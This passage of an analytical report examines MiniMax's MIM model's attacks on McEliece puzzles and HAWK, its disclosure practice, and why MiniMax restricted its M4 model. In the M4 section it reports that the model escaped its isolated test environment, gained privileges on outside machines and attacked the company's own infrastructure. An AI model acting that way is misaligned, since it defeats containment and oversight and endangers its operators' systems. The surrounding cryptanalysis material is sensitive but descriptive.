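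Adding rounds would be the simplest precaution, and ARADI is fast enough to allow it. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds, 20 rounds would take about 13 nanoseconds on the fastest hardware, still less than a quarter of the time the AES circuit takes. But memory systems have very tight timing limits, and even a small added delay might rule the cipher out for some processors. Extra rounds would make the known attacks harder but would not remove the slow mixing that made them possible.

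## Solved McEliece challenges and a faster HAWK attack

MIM's remaining results improve on attacks that other researchers had started. It recovered private keys for dozens of public puzzles modelled on the McEliece encryption system and sped up Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Leiphone says people already knew how to attack both problems, and that MIM made the existing methods much faster. MiniMax reports speedups of "hundreds to tens of thousands of times".

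### How the McEliece system works

Robert McEliece proposed his system in 1978. Like LOCKER and ROLLO-I, it hides a code that only the recipient can decode easily, but it uses a different family, called binary Goppa codes.

A binary Goppa code is defined by a secret list of n different elements from a finite field with 2^m elements and a secret polynomial of degree t over the same field. Its words are n bits long and carry k = n − mt bits of data. Anyone who knows the list and the polynomial can correct up to t wrong bits in a word. The public key is a matrix that generates the code without revealing either secret. To encrypt, the sender turns the message into a code word and flips t of its bits.

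In information-set decoding, an attacker treats the code as if it were random and searches for the flipped bits in one ciphertext, which reveals one message at a time. Key recovery instead uses the Goppa structure to work out the private key, or an equivalent one, from the public key.

Classic McEliece is a modern KEM built on the system, and its designers have long regarded information-set decoding as the main threat. The Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2^610* (2026) estimates that such an attack takes about 2^150 bit operations for the smallest parameter set (n = 3,488, t = 64). None of MIM's results are information-set decoding attacks.

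### The TII puzzles and their labels

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) announced its McEliece challenges in May 2023 and offered $75,000 in prizes. The contest has closed, but the puzzles remain public. TII says their purpose is to help understand the hardness of the problems behind modern versions of McEliece, such as Classic McEliece. It calls the puzzles decoding challenges, but separately lists those that ask the solver to find a private key given only the public key.

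Each key-recovery puzzle has a label that gives its estimated difficulty as an exponent of two. One puzzle, with n = 1,008, m = 10 and t = 11, has the label 252, which matches a simple estimate of the work needed to try every possible key. There are about 2^115.6 ways to choose 1,008 of the field's 1,024 elements and about 2^106.5 suitable polynomials. If testing each combination takes n³ steps, or about 2^29.9, the total is about 2^252 steps.

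The label therefore measures the work needed to try every key one by one, not the work needed for the best attack. It also doesn't track the size of the puzzles well. A much smaller puzzle, with n = 482 and t = 7, has the label 248 because its list leaves out 30 of the 512 field elements instead of 16 of 1,024, which allows many more combinations.

Bernstein objected to the labels the day after TII announced the challenges. He said t was surprisingly small in these puzzles, which leaves few possible polynomials and removes one of the main defences in McEliece's original design. He also said known algebraic techniques might recover the keys faster than TII estimated. TII conceded that its figures "might not precisely capture the difficulty", but the Classic McEliece team says TII never answered Bernstein's main complaint, that the puzzles were not scaled-down versions of the real system.

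Bernstein is one of Classic McEliece's designers and has a stake in this, but anyone can check the point from the code sizes. The share of each code word that carries data, k/n, is 89% in the 252 puzzle and 87% in the 248 puzzle, compared with 73% to 80% in the selected Classic McEliece parameter sets. A method published in 2010 can distinguish Goppa codes from random ones when this share is above roughly 92%, and the TII puzzles are much closer to that threshold than the real keys are.

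Researchers started to solve the harder puzzles in 2026. In June, Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) reported recovering keys for the puzzles labelled 83, 89, 119, 166, 210 and 248. An earlier paper had also covered all of these except 248, which took 64,000 seconds (nearly 18 hours) and more than 700 gigabytes of memory. Hemmert (2026) then solved several previously unsolved puzzles in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing*. Hemmert works at the BSI, the German agency that now advises against new deployments of Classic McEliece.

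AI had also contributed before MIM did. In August, Saarinen recovered five TII keys, including the one for the 252 puzzle, by replacing the slowest part of Hemmert's approach with a much faster step (*HOVER*, 2026). He says a large language model discovered the main shortcut.

### Ninety-four keys

MIM recovered private keys for 94 TII puzzles. TechNode says 55 of them had no previously published solution. Leiphone calls those 55 the first solutions in the world, a slightly stronger claim, because someone could have solved a puzzle without publishing the key.

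Neither outlet lists the labels or sizes of the 55 puzzles, and the number alone isn't enough to judge how far MIM advanced. Solving 55 puzzles only slightly larger than those already solved would be a smaller achievement than solving a few much larger ones. MiniMax calls the 55 "high-order instances", which suggests they come from the harder end of the list.

Anyone can quickly check a recovered key, so the count of 94 doesn't depend on trusting MiniMax. The speed claims are harder to check because they depend on the hardware, the puzzle and the earlier program used for comparison.

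### The 43,400-fold speedup

All the coverage repeats that MIM's solver is up to 43,400 times faster than earlier work. Leiphone illustrates this with a puzzle that used to take 9.2 hours and now takes 1.8 seconds on a 64-core server, but those times give a speedup of 18,400 (33,120 seconds divided by 1.8). Faisal compares the same 9.2 hours with a range of 1.8 to 5.36 seconds for MIM, and the slower end of that range gives an even smaller speedup.

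| Comparison | Earlier time | MIM's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press figures, fastest run | 9.2 hours | 1.8 seconds | 18,400 |
| Press figures, slowest run | 9.2 hours | 5.36 seconds | 6,200 |
| Briaud and colleagues' record for the 248 puzzle | 17.8 hours | 1.8 seconds | 35,600 |
| MIM's time needed to match the headline | 9.2 hours | 0.76 seconds | 43,400 |
| Earlier time needed to match the headline | 21.7 hours | 1.8 seconds | 43,400 |

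The third row is hypothetical, since no account includes a 1.8-second MIM run on the 248 puzzle. The last two rows show what would have to be true for the headline to follow from either reported time, but no account includes a run of 0.76 seconds or an earlier record of 21.7 hours.

The accounts also differ on whose record MIM beat. Leiphone attributes the 9.2 hours to a paper from a leading cryptography conference, while Faisal attributes it to Anthropic's multi-GPU cluster. Both could be right if Anthropic's researchers published the result at such a conference, but neither account names a paper. TechNode refers only to "existing implementations".

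These figures conflict, most likely because MiniMax measured many puzzles and the largest speedup and the best-known pair of times come from different ones. If so, 43,400 may be correct for a puzzle that no account identifies, and 18,400 is the largest speedup that the published times support.

Even the 18,400 ratio is based on elapsed times from different machines. If the earlier record came from a GPU cluster, MIM's solver used much less hardware, and its gain in efficiency is greater than the ratio. If it came from a program running on a few processor cores, some of the gain is due to MIM's 64 cores. Running both programs on the same puzzle and the same machine would settle this.

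Leiphone attributes the speed to a mathematical property MIM found, which shrinks the system of equations by a factor of up to 6.59, and to MIM's rewrite of the solver to make better use of modern processors. If the 6.59 refers to the number of unknowns, and the work grows with the cube of that number, as in the textbook method, the smaller system cuts the work by a factor of about 290. Better programming and different hardware would then account for the remaining factor of more than 60 out of 18,400, or about 150 out of 43,400.

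A smaller system of equations might also help against larger keys, depending on whether the property holds for them and whether the reduction grows with key size. A gain from better programming is more likely to shrink as keys get larger.

MiniMax could compare its results with earlier ones for the 39 puzzles with published solutions. It had no earlier running times for the other 55, unless the researchers ran an older program or extrapolated its running time themselves.

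### How far the solved puzzles are from real keys

Press accounts do not give the sizes of MIM's 94 puzzles, but the largest labels among the puzzles other researchers had solved by August 2026 indicate the scale.

| Key or puzzle | n | t | k/n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII puzzle labelled 248 | 482 | 7 | 87% | Key recovered in June 2026 |
| TII puzzle labelled 252 | 1,008 | 11 | 89% | Key recovered in August 2026 |
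| Largest solved puzzle in a separate 2019 series | 1,409 | 26 | 80% | Solved by June 2026 |
| Smallest Classic McEliece key | 3,488 | 64 | 78% | No practical attack |

The degree t matters more than the length n. The smallest real key has an n about 3.5 times that of the 252 puzzle and a t nearly six times as large, and the algebraic attacks depend heavily on t being small. Information-set decoding software from 2008 can decrypt a message encrypted with a toy key of size (482, 7) in 0.17 seconds on one core, but it can't feasibly perform the 2^150 operations needed for a real key. The speed of either kind of attack on puzzles this small therefore doesn't show how well it would work on real keys.

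The Classic McEliece team prefers the 2019 series because its codes keep k/n close to 80%, as real ones do. Researchers have solved the 28 smallest puzzles in that series. The team argues that anyone with a competitive new attack should be able to demonstrate it on these puzzles, which seems a fair test for MIM's solver too. None of the coverage reports that MIM solved any of them.

MIM's speed weakens one of the team's arguments. The team calculated that the 64,000-second key recovery was about 30 million times slower than reading a single message at the same size, assuming that it ran on 72 cores. Recovering the key would save work only for an attacker with more than 30 million ciphertexts. MIM's fastest run used 64 cores for 1.8 seconds, or about 115 core-seconds. If that run was on a puzzle of similar size, key recovery would save work after about 700 messages. At real sizes, it could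 still take far more work than reading the messages individually.

### Classic McEliece's margin

The team's note of 23 June was a reply to a paper by Briaud and colleagues that describes a "heuristic subexponential attack" on McEliece. An attack is subexponential if its work grows more slowly than any fixed number above 1 raised to the power of the problem size. Such attacks are faster than ordinary ones at large enough sizes, but may be far slower at the sizes people use.

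The note compares the paper's estimates with simpler attacks. For the smallest Classic McEliece key, the paper estimates that its distinguisher takes between 2^454 and 2^610 operations, depending on the method and the assumptions about linear algebra. A distinguisher only tells a public key from a random matrix, and key recovery by this method can't be faster. An attacker could instead guess the 256-bit seed from which the program generates the key. That takes at most 2^256 tries, which is far less work than the new attack, though neither is feasible.

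Briaud and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They removed the sentence "This breaks the scheme" from their abstract a few days after publication, and they say in their introduction that the attack does not break Classic McEliece's parameters. So the dispute was mainly about the title, the security labels and the missing comparisons with faster attacks.

If MIM's largest speedup, a factor of 43,400, carried over in full to this attack at the smallest real size, it would lower the estimate by about 15 bits, from 2^454 to 2^439. By that measure, the 94 solved puzzles barely affect Classic McEliece.

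However, the note no longer covers the latest work on key recovery. In August, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) published a much faster distinguisher in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*. Its running time is n raised to a power that grows only with the logarithm of n. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) stresses that this is not a break. Classic McEliece's designers relied only on messages being hard to recover, not on public keys looking random, so a distinguisher doesn't contradict their security claim. It does show that the structure of Goppa codes is easier to detect than researchers had believed.

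In October, Ivezic reported more serious estimates, which put key recovery itself below the claimed security. If they hold, the designers' old assumption that key recovery takes far more computation than reading messages no longer supports the claim. A 15-bit reduction would matter more against an estimate in that range than against 2^454. But nobody has shown that MIM's gains apply to the same method or persist at full size, and Saarinen found no indication that his own attack in its present form threatens the real parameters.

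MIM's dozens of solved puzzles could help settle this. Researchers can use them to measure how quickly the work grows as n and t increase, if they use the same program throughout and account for how unusual the TII sizes are. The more steeply the work grows with t, the more the results would support the designers' confidence over the BSI's caution.

ISO, the international standards body, added Classic McEliece to its standard for asymmetric ciphers in June 2026. NIST has not standardised it and chose another code-based KEM, HQC. One national security agency recommends against adopting Classic McEliece in new systems. The statement that MiniMax's work concerns no standards calls for care, because the puzzles come from the same family as this ISO-standardised scheme. The puzzles themselves are not standards, and MIM has not broken a standard.

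### HAWK and the lattice isomorphism problem

HAWK, like DRS, is a signature scheme built on lattices. It uses the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is a set of fairly short vectors that generates this grid. The public key gives the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but not their coordinates.

In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate the whole grid. Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their dot product, which fixes the angle, is 3. The public key would be these three numbers, and an attacker would have to find whole-number vectors that match them. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1) also match, because swapping the two coordinates preserves lengths and angles, and any matching pair works as a signing key.

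A person can solve this by hand in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions and HAWK-1024 uses 2,048. The general task is called the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one grid into another, given descriptions of two grids with the same shape. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B is the private key and B\* is its conjugate transpose, and the attacker has to find a suitable B from Q.

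A full table of numbers in 1,024 dimensions would make a very large public key. HAWK avoids this by using lattices with extra symmetry, called modules, which shrink B to a two-by-two table whose entries are elements of a number ring. This makes keys small and signatures fast, but HAWK's security then depends on the assumption that the symmetry doesn't help attackers. The module version of the problem, called module-LIP, is only a few years old.

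Mathematicians soon found cases where it does help. Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, trace the problem's use in cryptography to the 2022 paper that introduced HAWK. They describe a 2024 attack that solves it in polynomial time when the underlying number field is "totally real", a kind of field that cryptographers do not use. Their own attack covers more fields, because it needs only one way of representing the field's elements as real numbers. HAWK's fields, which contain complex roots of 1, have no such representation, so neither attack applies.

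### HAWK's last three months

NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its additional-signatures process in May 2026. According to The Hacker News, it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine remaining.

*Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers the secret key in probabilistic polynomial time if four number-theoretic assumptions hold. If correct, the result would make HAWK insecure at any usable key size. Saarinen disputed the claim in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk given in Santa Barbara in August 2026, arguing that the algorithm does not run in polynomial time. The result is not an established break of HAWK because it depends on the four assumptions.

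Anthropic's attack followed in July. According to Leiphone, Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in 60 hours, after HAWK had gone through two rounds of review over more than two years. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice to reduce the problem to a smaller one. It still takes exponential time, so HAWK would be secure again with much larger keys.

Anthropic describes the effect as halving the effective key size, though the exponents in the estimates for the real parameter sets fall by somewhat less than half. Key recovery drops from 2^150 to 2^108 operations for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Neither attack is practical. A billion computers each running a billion steps a second would need about ten million years for 2^108 steps. But HAWK-512 was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and HAWK-1024 as hard as AES with a 256-bit key, so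 both security claims were false.

The demonstration on HAWK-256, which the designers had published as a target for cryptanalysts, took 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 cores, according to The Hacker News.

HAWK's team then withdrew the scheme, and both Leiphone and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* attribute the withdrawal to the attack. Only Leiphone says it happened the day after the attack became public. The paper says that NIST's status page records a voluntary withdrawal in July 2026 and that the team confirmed it in a statement.

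HAWK's designers withdrew it even though nobody can run the attack at full size. They could have enlarged the keys, but keys about twice as large would have removed most of HAWK's advantage in size and speed over its rivals, which was its main attraction. The attack does not apply to Falcon, the lattice signature scheme that NIST has already selected, so the damage to lattice signatures in general is limited.

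### What thirty minutes on one core adds

MiniMax's result came four months after the withdrawal. Faisal reports that MIM recovered an equivalent private key in 30 minutes on one core and compares this with Anthropic's run of nearly four hours on a 96-core server. The comparison implies that MIM attacked the same HAWK-256 challenge.

Anthropic's run took 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 cores, or about 355 core-hours (384 if the time is rounded up to four hours). MIM's run took half an hour on one core. Anthropic's run therefore used roughly 710 times as much computing, but took only about seven times as long. Core-hours are a better measure of efficiency than elapsed time, although cores differ in speed and a single run of a randomised search can be lucky.

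Some of the speedup may have been easy to find. Anthropic's researchers only needed a program that showed the attack worked, and they had little reason to optimise it once it finished in an afternoon. MIM also started with a published paper and working code, whereas Mythos Preview had to discover the idea.

The speedup reduces the work by about 9.5 bits. If all of it applied to HAWK-512, the estimated work would fall from 2^108 to between 2^98 and 2^99 operations, which is still far too many to carry out. The conclusion about HAWK would also stay the same, because Anthropic's attack had already disproved the security claim by a much wider margin.

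Anthropic's attack is a new break because it changed how the work grows with key size. It therefore weakens larger keys more, lowering the estimate by 42 bits for HAWK-512 and 106 bits for HAWK-1024. A program that runs 710 times faster at every size lowers both estimates by the same 9.5 bits. MIM's improvement would count as a new attack only if its advantage also grew with key size, and a comparison at a single size cannot show whether it does.

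Researchers could test this by timing both programs on HAWK keys smaller and larger than HAWK-256. They could test the McEliece solver the same way. MIM has at least made such experiments easier, because a run that used to take an afternoon on a large server now takes half an hour on a laptop.

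## What the designers and MiniMax did next

According to Faisal, MiniMax says it notified the designers of the affected schemes before publishing. He gives no names or dates, so it is unclear how much notice they had. He also doesn't say whether the company told the teams whose only problem was a coding error.

Anthropic was more specific about how it disclosed the attack on HAWK. It gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it after 20 July, so they had at least three weeks to study it. It timed the announcement to coincide with a message to NIST's public mailing list, asked academics to confirm the findings, and sent advance copies to US government and industry partners.

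Advance notice normally gives a software company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. A hash function that its designer withdrew during the SHA-3 contest has no users to protect, so telling the designer in advance mainly helps get the facts right. COLM's designers, for example, could have said before publication whether MIM's forgery contradicts their proof.

Telling the designers about a coding error doesn't alert other programmers who may have copied the faulty code. The maintainers of Bouncy Castle's Java version of ISAP, for example, would need to know exactly what MIM found in the reference code. They can't learn this from MiniMax's post, which gives one list of errors for five packages.

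### No reported replies

Coverage of the release up to 8 December contains no reports of a reply from the designers of COLM, SBC-VOLE, ARADI, LOCKER or ROLLO, or of any withdrawal, repair or written defence of these schemes since 20 November. A designer may have posted a correction that journalists missed, and 18 days is a short time in academic research.

| Scheme | What its designers had last done | Reported response | Most useful next step |
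|---|---|---|---|
| COLM | Published the full design in a journal in 2024 | None | Compare the forgery with the proof |
| SBC-VOLE | Presented it at ASIACRYPT in December 2025 | None | Test the attack on larger sizes |
| ARADI | Fixed a flaw in its companion scheme, LLAMA | None | Publish the design criteria or add rounds |
| LOCKER | Merged it into ROLLO | None | Mark the old package as broken |
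| ROLLO-I | Enlarged its parameters in April 2020 | None | Run the attack on the enlarged sizes |

The designers of LOCKER and ROLLO have little need to reply. NIST dropped ROLLO in 2020, and several of its designers had helped write the attacks that disproved its claims. A reply matters more for COLM and SBC-VOLE, whose security claims no one had disproved when MiniMax published.

Designers sometimes defend a scheme in public. In its note of June 2026, the Classic McEliece team objected that a new paper had estimated the work of key recovery "by extrapolation from a few tiny examples". This defence works against an estimate but not against a valid collision or a recovered key. To those, the designer can only reply that the attacker broke something other than the scheme, such as a faulty program or an outdated version, or had access that the security claim rules out. COLM's designers may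 be able to reply in this way.

### The choices open to designers

The simplest way to repair a public-key scheme is to use larger parameters, but this makes its keys larger and the scheme slower. ROLLO's suggested replacement parameters made public keys about 50% larger, while HAWK would have needed keys about twice as large. Larger parameters only help if they make the attack much harder. MIM broke every proposed size of LOCKER in about 2 seconds, so a modest increase would probably achieve little.

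Changing a construction can remove the weakness, but designers then need a new security analysis and lose much of the confidence built by years of scrutiny of the old version. The change may also only weaken the attack, as probably happened when the DRS team changed the scheme's key generation. COLM might need only a small change if its flaw lies in one rule, such as the handling of an incomplete final block, but the old and new versions might still be unable to decrypt each other's messages.

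Correcting code is usually easy. The repair to DRS is one character, and genuine signatures stay valid. A cipher program that skips rounds is harder to fix because the corrected program produces different ciphertexts. Anyone who had stored data with the old program would have to decrypt it with that program and encrypt it again with the new one, and the designers would have to issue new test values. These repairs also need someone willing to make them, and the DRS project page lists no update since 2018.

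Retiring a scheme that nobody uses doesn't disrupt anyone. HAWK's team chose to retire their scheme in July. Anyone who uses COLM could move to Deoxys-II, which the CAESAR committee ranked above it for the same purpose. But retiring a scheme doesn't take its paper or program offline, so designers should also put a clear warning on the project page.

### What outside cryptographers have said

Researchers have taken notice of the release but have published little assessment of it. Leiphone reports that Henry Yuen, a quantum cryptography expert at Columbia University, cited the results in a talk as an example of frontier work, and that members of Anthropic's team shared them. Faisal names one of those members, the researcher Levent Alpöge. Neither Leiphone nor Faisal says that Yuen or the Anthropic team members ran the code. Faisal wrote on 23 November that nobody had yet established an independent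 reproduction.

The most detailed outside comment comes from an unnamed cryptographer who worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics and whose conditions for a sound result Leiphone quotes. The Waterfall collisions meet most of those conditions, because a collision attack needs no queries and anyone can check a collision by hashing the two messages. The press accounts omit more of the relevant figures for ARADI and SBC-VOLE, and the place to look for them is MiniMax's technical reports. Third-party confirmation, another of the conditions, is still open for every result.

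Olejnik and Naskrecki apply a similar standard in their AI-assisted work. Their agents produce many candidate attacks, most of them wrong, and the researchers never treat the model's output as evidence. A candidate must pass an exact calculation, a control test and a comparison with the original paper, which is the check COLM most needs.

In July, four months before MiniMax's release, Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known argument about what such attacks are good for. He was writing about Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES. In his blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, he cautions that experts in the two areas may disagree with him. Leiphone quotes his view that AI is strongest at trying existing mathematical tools in every combination, more thoroughly than people do. MIM improved known methods in its work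 on HAWK and the McEliece puzzles, which fits that description.

### Attacking schemes before anyone depends on them

Green's main point is that the timing is good. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 29 July, Green notes that the world is replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with post-quantum schemes based on newer mathematical problems. Many candidates are still under consideration, so he thinks there could be no better time for "a massive new public cryptanalysis capability". An attack found now removes a weak candidate before anyone depends on it, and researchers gain confidence in those that survive.

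He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if the world turns out to be "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where secure hash functions and signatures exist but public-key encryption does not. There would then be no surviving schemes to choose from, at least for public-key encryption.

The argument seems right, and the events of early December show how disruptive a late discovery can be. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. BagheeraAltered's newsletter item *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (2026) reports that both companies have moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare now aims to finish its move in 2027 instead of 2029.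 By contrast, nobody had to replace a working system when HAWK was withdrawn.

However, most of MIM's targets don't fit Green's description. NIST had rejected the old candidates years earlier, and HAWK's team had already withdrawn it. The argument applies best to SBC-VOLE, which is new enough that nobody is likely to depend on it, and to ARADI, whose designers could still add rounds. China's NGCC competition is a better example than anything in MiniMax's release, because the attacks Ivezic describes came while the candidates were still being evaluated.

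People will also gain confidence in the surviving schemes only if they know that someone seriously tried to break them and failed. A list of the schemes MIM failed to break, with the time it spent on each, would bring the release much closer to what Green hopes for.

### Who can use MIM

MiniMax has not released MIM's weights, the files others would need to run or copy the model, and it offers no API through which programmers could query it. Qualified researchers can request access by email, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). CoinLab notes that the attack code is public but outsiders cannot test the model that produced it.

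They therefore have to trust MiniMax about whether MIM worked without hints, how often it failed and how much the researchers steered it. MiniMax could largely solve this problem by giving a few independent cryptographers access to MIM and permission to publish what they find.

Publishing the code while keeping the model private is reasonable. Each program attacks one fixed target, usually a scheme nobody uses, but someone with access to MIM could direct it at systems people depend on.

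### The restrictions on M4

MiniMax released its new flagship model, M4, two weeks after the cryptography results. 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命* dates the launch to 3 December and CoinLab to 4 December. Customers can use M4 through MiniMax's coding product and API, but the company has weakened some of the model's abilities in the public version. It has also delayed releasing the weights until internal and third-party safety evaluations are complete, which it hopes will take only weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

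AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) presents code-breaking as the reason. The company's reasons were broader, as Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, explains in the state-run *Global Times*. MiniMax said that during testing and training M4 had shown three worrying abilities:

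- It broke peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes for which nobody had reported a break.
- It found and patched many previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source software that people actually use.
- It combined flaws to escape its isolated test environment, gain extra privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences.

The second and third abilities are the more urgent reasons to restrict a public model, because flaws in widely used software can harm people immediately, while the published cryptographic breaks affect schemes with few or no users.

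It is unclear how M4 relates to MIM. AIAIAI.FYI, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that MiniMax's AI safety head said an M4 model broke several algorithms submitted to NIST, which sounds much like the November results. CoinLab treats the two as separate models. If the unrestricted M4 has abilities close to MIM's, MiniMax was about to release a model similar to the one it had decided to keep internal, and the restrictions make sense.

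The full version will go only to vetted institutions, which Ma describes as a limited set of compliant research institutions within China. That would exclude many of the people best able to use it for defense, including most of the designers whose schemes MIM attacked.

MiniMax can tighten the limits on a hosted model or block a user who abuses it at any time, but it can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A skilled group may also be able to retrain a weakened model to restore what the company removed. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.7 terabytes at one byte each. Few individuals could run a model that size, but well-funded organisations could. The evaluations therefore need to test how easily someone could undo the restrictions.

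Other Chinese companies are making similar changes. Ma reports that DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly introduced new restrictions.

### Did MiniMax break NIST standards?

NIST standardised none of the schemes in MiniMax's release, so reports that the company's models broke NIST standards are wrong. AIAIAI.FYI's wording, "submitted to" NIST, is correct.

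The timing probably added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on attacks against lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two days later the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and M4 followed a day or two after that. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes the resulting rumours that no encryption was safe. It found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in actual use. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses behind the NSA's advice were separate from the four papers. MiniMax was not involved in the papers or the NSA's advice.

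### Should MiniMax have published working code?

The best argument for publishing attack code is that it makes an attack much easier to check. The Hacker News reports that researchers spent several hundred hours checking Anthropic's attack on 7-round AES, which nobody can run. Designers can also run the code on a repaired version of their scheme, and other researchers can measure how quickly an attack slows as keys grow.

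The main argument against publishing working attack code is that it's hard to establish that nobody uses a scheme, since programmers can copy reference code without telling its designers. Working code also lowers the skill an attacker needs, and people or AI models may adapt it to related schemes that do have users. The McEliece solver deserves the most thought because products already use larger keys from the same family.

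Unlike MiniMax, OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods for the weaknesses they confirmed on 5 December. They have not said which algorithms are affected, what resources an attack would take or whether it would need a quantum computer. That is defensible if people still rely on those algorithms, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger. CoinLab links a fall in the price of bitcoin to worries about such weaknesses.

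Publishing the attacks on the old hash functions and rank-metric schemes was clearly right, since it helps research and there is almost nobody it could harm. For the coding errors, MiniMax should ideally have searched public software for copies and warned the maintainers before releasing exploits. It may have done so, but the accounts of its disclosure mention only the schemes' designers.
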